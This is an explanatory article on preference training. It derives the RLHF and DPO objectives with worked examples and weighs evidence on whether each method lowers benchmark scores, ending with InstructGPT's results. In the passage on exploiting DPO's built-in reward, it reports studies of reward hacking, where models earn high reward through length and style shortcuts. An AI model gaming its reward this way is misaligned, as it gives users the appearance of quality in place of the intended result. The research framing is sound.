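# Do preference optimisation methods lower language models' benchmark scores? DPO and RLHF compared

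## How preference training works and what counts as a benchmark regression

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to train a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. Developers use them to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. This training sometimes lowers scores on tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics or code. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the phrase "alignment tax" for the drop in benchmark performance that comes from making a model better behaved, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to RLHF. Whether DPO lowers scores, and whether it does so more or less than RLHF, depends partly on how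 the two methods work and partly on what counts as a loss.

### From pretraining to preference training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining sets the network's weights by next-token prediction on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Most of the knowledge that benchmarks measure comes from this stage. But a pretrained model is awkward to use, because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question.

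Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers written by people or a stronger model. In the third stage, preference training, a person or another AI model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

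The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the comparisons, in which labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

### The RLHF objective

RLHF splits preference training into two parts. The first is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Fitting it requires a rule that connects numbers with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

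$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, a property that DPO relies on.

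The second part is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO); group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a later alternative. What the algorithm maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

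The first term is the expected reward over prompts and the model's own answers. On its own, it would favour whatever answers the reward model scores highest, even if they are strange. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps the answers varied.

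The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model from the reference model. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50% under the reference model, and training moves the split to 90/10, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. The coefficient $\beta$ converts the divergence into units of reward. This change reduces the reward by 0.37 at $\beta = 1$ and by 0.037 at $\beta = 0.1$, so a lower $\beta$ allows more movement.

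### The DPO loss in four steps

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and arrive at a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Step 1 is to solve the objective on paper. Dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Now define

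$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, the best possible model is $\pi^*$. The probability it gives each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the answer's reward. In the two-answer example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal model gives the better answer a probability of 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 0.1$.

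Step 2 solves the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

So far this is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write.

Step 3 substitutes the expression into the Bradley-Terry model, once for the chosen answer $y_w$ and once for the rejected answer $y_l$:

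$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta \log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta\log Z(x)\Big).$$

Step 4 is the cancellation. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and in the difference it disappears. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum, ask for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

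$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta \log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The average is over a dataset of preference pairs, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is the preference margin. Each half of the margin acts as a reward, which is why Lambert argues in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does learn a reward model, contained within the language model. DPO's equivalence with RLHF has limits. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not throughout training.

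PPO trains on answers the model has just written (on-policy data), whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand (offline data).

### One preference pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18, so at the outset it favours the worse one. Before any training the two models are identical, the margin is zero, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training the log-probabilities are −19 and −21. The chosen answer has gained 1 nat and the rejected one has lost 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is

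$$0.1 \times \big(1 - (-3)\big) = 0.4,$$

and since $\sigma(0.4) = 0.599$, the loss is $-\ln 0.599 = 0.513$.

The loss would also be 0.513 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 nats and the rejected answer's by 6. The loss depends on the difference between these two changes, so it can decrease even when both answers become less likely.

In the RLHF formula $\beta$ multiplies an explicit penalty, whereas in DPO it sets how far the log-probabilities of the two answers must move apart, relative to the reference model, before the loss flattens out. Reducing the loss for a pair to 0.05 takes a margin ($\beta$ times this shift) of about 3. That means a shift of 6 nats at $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and 30 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. A shift of 30 nats changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about ten trillion, but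 it averages only 0.1 nats per token over a 300-token answer.

### The benchmarks that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Eight of them turn up again and again in studies of preference training:

- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing several steps of arithmetic, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
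- SQuAD has questions whose answer is a stretch of a Wikipedia passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built the first version, and Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added over 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer.
- DROP, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, also tests reading, but the reader has to add, count or sort things mentioned in the paragraph.
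- HellaSwag is a test of common sense: a woman sits down at a piano, and the model must pick what happens next. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, used machine-written wrong options, selected to fool other models.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems; a solution counts if it passes the unit tests.
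- IFEval contains about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Its source is Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*.
- TydiQA covers question answering in 11 languages; Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, collected the questions directly in each language, without translation.

The number of questions in a benchmark affects how to interpret small score differences. A two-point difference is about three problems on HumanEval and about 280 of the 14,079 test questions on MMLU.

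### The choice of baseline

A capability regression is a fall in a benchmark score relative to a named earlier version of the same model. The version must be named because a model at the end of the training sequence has several earlier versions. In an invented example, a developer takes a released chat model that has already been through SFT and a round of preference training, and trains it further with DPO. The final model scores 52 on GSM8K and 62 on MMLU.

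| Baseline | GSM8K at baseline | Change to final model | MMLU at baseline | Change to final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 40 | +12 | 64 | −2 |
| SFT model | 55 | −3 | 61 | +1 |
| Already instruction-tuned model | 50 | +2 | 60 | +2 |

Whether training has caused a regression depends on the baseline. The trained model scores higher on mathematics and somewhat lower on knowledge than the pretrained model, but lower on mathematics and higher on knowledge than the SFT model. It shows no regression compared with the model the developer actually started from.

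To judge DPO itself, the right baseline is the model immediately before DPO, here the instruction-tuned version, because any earlier baseline mixes in the effects of other stages. But this baseline leaves out earlier losses, such as the four points of MMLU the invented model lost before DPO began, and a method may look harmless because it starts from a model with less to lose. The pretrained baseline measures the effect of the whole training sequence. Ouyang and colleagues used it for the original "alignment tax", measuring regressions against GPT-3. However, pretrained models often need worked examples in the prompt before they answer in the expected format, so part of any gain over them may come from following that format rather than from better mathematics.

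Whether a model counts as having regressed also depends on how its benchmark scores are averaged. *InstructReplay* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, measures forgetting as the average decline over five benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and an extended HumanEval, and counts any gain as zero. A model that gains five points on one test and loses five on another therefore shows forgetting by this measure, even though its simple average is unchanged.

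The same can happen within a single benchmark. If a model loses eight answers it used to get right and gains eight others, its accuracy doesn't change, and *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that comparing accuracy before and after cannot reveal the eight losses. To detect such losses, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the individual questions whose answers go from right to wrong, then subtract the number expected from guessing alone. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, their formula attributes right-to-wrong changes on about 2% of all questions to guessing.

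### Three meanings of a lower score

Even with the baseline settled, a drop in a benchmark score can mean that the model has lost the skill, that it still has the skill but no longer shows it by default, or that it answered correctly but the scoring method failed to recognise the answer.

The first two look identical in a table of scores. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe the difference as one between erased and hidden knowledge, and note that accuracy at a single point in training cannot separate them. Changing the prompt, for instance by adding worked examples, can separate them, and so can brief retraining. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) uses retraining, training the model for one pass on half of the old task's data and then testing it on the other half. If accuracy on the other half returns to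 nearly its old level, the model must have kept the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues likewise caution that their own measure may pick up a failure to elicit knowledge rather than its loss.

If a model keeps a skill but doesn't use it when asked a plain question, the user still gets a worse answer. A scoring failure may not harm the user in the same way, because a correct answer can score badly. Reading tests such as SQuAD compare the model's words with a reference answer, by exact match or by F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced). *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a model asked where the band One Direction are from, with "London, England" as the reference. If the model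 replies "One Direction are from London, England", it gets 0 for exact match. Two of its six words are in the reference, so precision is one third, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5.

This matters more for preference training than for most other kinds, because people tend to prefer friendly, full answers. *Question* (2024), a study of language models on SQuAD 2.0, traces opening phrases such as "Sure, your answer is" to this preference, and strips some of the padding before scoring. A model could therefore become more pleasant and lose many points without becoming less accurate.

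The last two meanings overlap. Harmon and colleagues found that some models answered a multiple-choice question with the number in the correct option instead of its letter, and others put the answer inside Python code. A lenient scorer would mark these answers correct. But the prompt had asked for a particular format, and a model that used to follow such instructions and no longer does has arguably lost an ability, though not the one the benchmark was meant to measure.

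## The argument that unconstrained reward maximisation causes regression

A common-sense explanation for lower benchmark scores blames the pursuit of reward, and it predicts that RLHF should do more damage than DPO. In numbered form:

1. The reward used in preference training leaves out most of the skills that benchmarks measure.
2. Maximising that reward without limit moves the model far from where it started.
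3. Such movement destroys skills that the reward does not protect.
4. RLHF maximises the reward without limit, and DPO does not.
5. So RLHF causes larger capability regressions than DPO.

Different authors have argued for the separate premises, several of them while writing about something other than benchmarks.

### Who has argued for each premise

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) come closest to the first premise in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, where they write that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want, with a limited ability to fit their feedback. This is a weaker claim than saying that the reward leaves out arithmetic or reading. People tend to prefer correct answers when they can tell which ones are correct, so a reward model may protect some benchmark skills without anyone intending it. How much it protects them depends on the preference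 data.

Korbak and colleagues give much stronger support to the second premise. If training maximises expected reward and nothing else, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi state the same result as a theorem, under the name "preference collapse", and add that such a model ignores minority preferences. Korbak and colleagues note that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would produce the collapse, and they list earlier work in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied, in tasks from translation to code generation.

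A faulty reward makes the problem worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reward model's scores become less reliable during reinforcement learning, because the reward model was trained only on the SFT model's answers and the language model drifts steadily away from the SFT model. According to the paper, standard RLHF may fail to find the optimal model even with unlimited training data.

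On the third premise, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that reward rose during an RLHF run while translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. It treats the alignment tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns something new. The methods it tried for reducing the tax also reduced the reward, as one would expect if the same change in the model produced both. But scores falling as reward rises doesn't show that the reward caused the losses, and a chattier style lowers reading comprehension scores more easily than others.

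*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) comes closest to the fourth premise. The paper attributes PPO's poor results in its experiments to severe reward over-optimisation, and DPO's better results to the fact that DPO uses no reward model during training. The experiments compared answer quality, not benchmark skills. According to the paper, DPO also over-optimises, by overfitting to its training pairs.

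### Three answers and a penalty

A small example shows how the first three premises fit together. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the three add up to one. At $\beta = 1$ the products before rescaling are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79, so C's probability is 1.48/2.79, or 53%.

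| Model | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty still applies, but the optimum is almost the same as without it, because the solution depends only on $r/\beta$. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so $\beta$ gives little indication of how tightly RLHF constrains a model unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

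Suppose the prompt is a benchmark question and the scorer accepts only A, perhaps because A is the terse answer and C the friendly one. Accuracy falls from 50% to 18% at $\beta = 1$, and to practically zero at $\beta = 0.1$. If the scorer accepts only C, accuracy rises from 20% to 53%, and then to almost 100%. The distance moved, in nats, is the same in both cases. So we can't tell from distance alone whether a model has lost anything. The third premise works only together with the first, because movement does harm where the reward favours something other than the correct answer.

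A small KL divergence from the original model limits how much accuracy can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the model answers a question correctly can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence on that question. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to ten percentage points, and one of 0.32 nats limits it to 40. However, the RLHF penalty applies to the training prompts, and the model may move more or less on benchmark questions.

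The loss of variety that Korbak and colleagues describe is also not quite the same as a lower benchmark score. If a question has one right answer and the model collapses onto it, its score goes up. They grant that one could argue only the best output matters for tasks such as translation. But they reply that a model with a full spread of answers can report its own uncertainty, and that methods which sample many answers and take the most common one depend on that spread.

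### RLHF has a penalty, and DPO starts from the same objective

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the KL penalty in standard RLHF's objective limits reward maximisation. Korbak and colleagues, who supply the best argument for the second premise, even credit the method's success to the penalty rather than the reward. In their account, the reference model is a prior belief about good text, the reward is evidence, and the optimum is the updated belief. Developers can also limit how far the model moves from the reference model in other ways. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that PPO's own objective restrains each step, and cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that an explicit penalty produced no more true reward than stopping early at the same KL.

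In defence of the argument, the penalty may be too weak to matter, as the row for $\beta = 0.1$ shows. But this applies to DPO as well as RLHF, because they share the penalised objective. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes DPO as solving that objective exactly, for the given data and the constraint that $\beta$ sets. Under ideal conditions, the table above therefore describes both methods.

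A model can exploit the reward built into DPO, even though DPO training uses no separate reward model and so never relies on one to score unfamiliar answers. A survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, cites studies that found reward hacking in both DPO and RLHF, where models earn high reward through shortcuts such as length and style without producing the intended result. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that DPO can also reach any solution that PPO finds by exploiting its reward model.

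If DPO and RLHF differ in how far they move a model, it must be because those ideal conditions are not fully met. The best-known argument about what happens in that case suggests that DPO is less constrained than RLHF.

### When one answer always wins

The argument comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). If people always prefer one answer to another, the reward difference that fits the data best is infinite, because under the Bradley-Terry model no finite difference gives a preference probability of 100%. With an infinite reward difference, the formula for the optimal model gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever $\beta$ is.

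Preferences in small datasets are often unanimous. A pair of answers with only one judgement always has a unanimous preference. If 80% of people would prefer the first answer, three independent judgements will all favour it about 51% of the time.

The shift $h$ is the amount, in nats, by which training has moved the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair apart relative to the reference model. If the labels for the pair are split 80 to 20, the DPO loss is lowest at $h = \ln 4/\beta$, which is 1.4 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 14 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, and the penalty works as intended. If every label favours the same response, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\beta h})$, which keeps decreasing however large $h$ becomes.

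To fix this, Azar and colleagues first write preference training in a general form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $y$ comes from the model in training, $y'$ comes from whatever produced the comparison data, and $\Psi$ converts a preference probability $p$ into a payoff. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to a payoff equal to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% then adds 2.3 to the payoff, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and the payoff becomes infinite at certainty. The proposed alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses $p$ itself as the payoff, which is at most 1 and so can't overwhelm the penalty.

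For a pair of answers, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

What IPO bounds is the payoff, and therefore the target for the shift. The loss itself grows without bound once the model overshoots:

| Shift $h$ (nats) | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | DPO loss, β = 1 | IPO loss, β = 0.1 | IPO loss, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 25 | 0.25 |
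| 5 | 0.474 | 0.0067 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.00005 | 25 | 90.25 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | about 10⁻²² | 2,025 | 2,450.25 |

With IPO, training should stop at 5 nats when $\beta = 0.1$ and at half a nat when $\beta = 1$. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and people always prefer the first, IPO's optimum gives the first answer 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at all three values of $\beta$.

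Azar and colleagues also trained toy models for 18,000 steps on a problem with three possible answers. When the data ranked the answers in a consistent order, DPO converged on the top answer at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as the penalty grew. They observe that the opposite case is more common in real data, where an answer never wins a comparison, often because it appears only once. The probability of such an answer heads towards zero.

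### Why RLHF may escape the problem

In theory, an RLHF reward model trained on the same unanimous labels should also learn infinite reward differences, but in practice it doesn't. Azar and colleagues argue that developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits, and that this underfitting keeps the final model near the reference. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that reward models typically give scores within a limited range, such as −3 to 3, whereas DPO's log-ratio has no limit. In that range, the scores of two answers can differ by at most 6. If the answers start out equally likely, the better one then reaches a probability of at most 99.8% at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 10$, so the penalty still limits how far the model moves from the reference.

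*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the warning that DPO may produce under-regularised models, and *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests that DPO may be less regularised and less robust than RLHF. An Alignment Forum post, *direct preference optimization in one minute*, treats the same feature as an advantage, because DPO has no reward model that can underfit. Both views can be right, since a reward model that underfits loses information about what people want but also limits how far training pushes the language model to please them.

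The theory may not carry over directly to real training runs, because it describes where DPO would end up after unlimited training, and developers stop long before that. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy. Before the limit, $\beta$ still controls how far the model moves. The pull towards larger shifts also weakens, since each further tenfold cut in the loss requires another $2.3/\beta$ nats of shift and reduces the loss by less. The toy models give each answer its own parameter, whereas a language model's answers all share the same weights. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

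*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO also has a gap, because it controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model. Take three answers with reference probabilities of one third each, and comparisons that cover only the first two, with the first always winning. At $\beta = 1$, the IPO loss is lowest when the first answer is 1.65 times as probable as the second. Probabilities of 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34 satisfy this, with a divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model. Probabilities of 0.016, 0.010 and 0.974 give the same loss, but the divergence is 0.96 nats and nearly all the probability is on an answer that nobody judged. DPO has the same weakness, which makes likelihood displacement possible.

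### Exact conditions for a difference

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever some finite reward function fits the preferences best, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) contains a lemma to the same effect. Requiring a finite reward function rules out exactly the case in which one answer always wins.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition, which concerns the reference model. They claim that the methods pursue the same objective only if, for every pair in the data,

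$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) \;>\; -\,\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

In words, the reference model must not favour the rejected answer so strongly that the reward can't overturn it. In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected answers had reference log-probabilities of −20 and −18. Suppose the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum shifts the gap by 10 nats in the chosen answer's favour, so the chosen answer finishes 8 nats ahead. At $\beta = 1$, the shift is only 1 nat, and the chosen answer finishes 1 nat behind. Under RLHF's objective, this is the best trade between reward and movement from the reference model. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO keeps widening the gap beyond this point.

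The condition correctly identifies the pairs for which RLHF's optimum still favours the worse answer, but it doesn't seem to be what separates RLHF from DPO. When the dataset contains both kinds of label in the 73-to-27 proportion that goes with a reward difference of 1, the DPO loss is lowest at a shift of exactly $1/\beta$, the same as for RLHF, even at $\beta = 1$, where the condition fails. If the dataset contains only wins for the better answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the shift grows, even where the condition holds. The proof by Yang and colleagues enlarges the margin slightly and shows that the loss goes down, but this is true of any pair whose labels all go in one direction. The requirement that the best-fitting reward be finite accounts for both cases.

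Their measurements also need careful interpretation. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, they found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition at $\beta = 0.1$. But the right-hand side of the inequality averaged only 0.20 nats in absolute value, while the left-hand side had a standard deviation of 46.69. The reward therefore has little effect on whether a pair violates the condition, and 45.5% is roughly the share of pairs in which the model already gave the rejected answer a higher probability. An average of 0.20 also implies a typical reward difference of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, that would mean people choose the better answer 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on some other scale.

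Violations on that scale did not coincide with an obvious loss of ability. DPO raised the same model's strict accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, from 32.35% to 34.01%.

### Limited models and limited data

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a network can't represent the ideal solution. They judge each method by the true reward of its answers minus the KL penalty, and begin by assuming unlimited preference data.

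| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Language model can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

When only the language model is too limited, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then train the language model to score as high on it as possible. DPO trains the language model to reproduce the recorded preferences as closely as possible, which may result in a different model. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF loses information while fitting it, a stage that DPO skips.

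Shi and colleagues think the language model is more likely to fall short. A reward model has to score only finished answers, while a language model trained with DPO has to build the reward into every token. This is harder because it requires learning how promising each half-written answer is. It also takes more data. In a constructed task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, the error after $n$ comparisons shrinks like $k\log d/n$ for a suitable reward model and no faster than $d/n$ for DPO. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants.

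Their experiments used OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, with another model standing in for the true reward. They compared RLHF with an online form of DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the model as it trains. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better when they froze half of the language model's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model.

These results do not cover benchmark scores. If the reward leaves out arithmetic, the method that better optimises reward minus KL isn't necessarily the one that better preserves arithmetic. The theorems do, however, rule out a single ranking of the two methods that holds for every model and dataset. The form of the penalty is also open to question. A footnote in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence gives an algorithm that is provably robust to over-optimisation,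 unlike standard DPO.

### What should happen if the argument is right

The first three premises survive as hypotheses about both methods. The fourth is false as stated, and the case of unanimous labels gives a reason to expect the reverse. Between them, the original argument and its critics make predictions that experiments can check:

- If movement destroys skills, scores should fall further as $\beta$ gets smaller or training gets longer, for RLHF and DPO alike. Removing the penalty from RLHF should make its losses worse.
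- If the losses come from what the reward leaves out, they should fall mainly on skills that the preference data neglect. Adding preference pairs about mathematics should protect mathematics.
- If RLHF is more harmful because it maximises harder, it should lose more than DPO when both start from the same model and use the same preferences. Larger losses under DPO would fit the account of Azar and colleagues better.
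- If one-sided labels leave DPO without a stopping point, its losses should grow with repeated passes over the same pairs. A higher $\beta$ should slow this down without ending it, and IPO should hold up better over long runs.
- If movement on the training prompts is a poor guide to movement elsewhere, some models should lose benchmark points despite a small measured KL, and others should keep their scores despite a large one.

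## Benchmark scores before and after RLHF

The most direct way to test whether RLHF reduces a model's capabilities is to run the same benchmarks before and after it. Results differ across models. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT lost about 21 points on a reading test, while Anthropic's larger models gained on nearly every test. This comparison measures the combined effect of the algorithm, preference data, training prompts and reward model. It can show that scores fell, but finding the cause requires experiments that change one of these at a time.

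### InstructGPT's losses on reading and translation

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). They published scores for four versions of each: pretrained GPT-3, an SFT model, one trained with PPO, and one trained with PPO-ptx, a variant of PPO that mixes in pretraining text. The table shows scores for the largest size. These are F1 for the two reading tests, percentage correct for HellaSwag, and BLEU for French-to-English translation. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

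| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
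| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Without worked examples, the PPO model scored 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD, 15 below on translation, 14 below on DROP and 4 below on HellaSwag. Some other scores rose. Accuracy on RTE, which tests whether a conclusion follows from a passage, rose from 56% to 70%, though RTE has only 277 questions.

Some of the losses came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before reinforcement learning. On DROP without worked examples, the SFT model had already lost 12 of the 14 points. Worked examples brought it back to GPT-3's level, so it could apparently still do the task, but no longer did so by default. The PPO model stayed 7 points behind GPT-3 even with examples. On SQuAD and translation, most of the gap appeared only in the PPO model.

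The SFT column is only an approximate "before" measurement for PPO, because PPO started from different SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models in the table for 16 passes over the example answers, whereas the models they used to start PPO had made two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in. This may explain why, at the smallest size, the SFT model scored 36.9 on SQuAD and the PPO model 45.4. PPO probably started from a less damaged model, so reinforcement learning may not have restored anything there. The total change from GPT-3 is therefore more reliable than its split between SFT and PPO.

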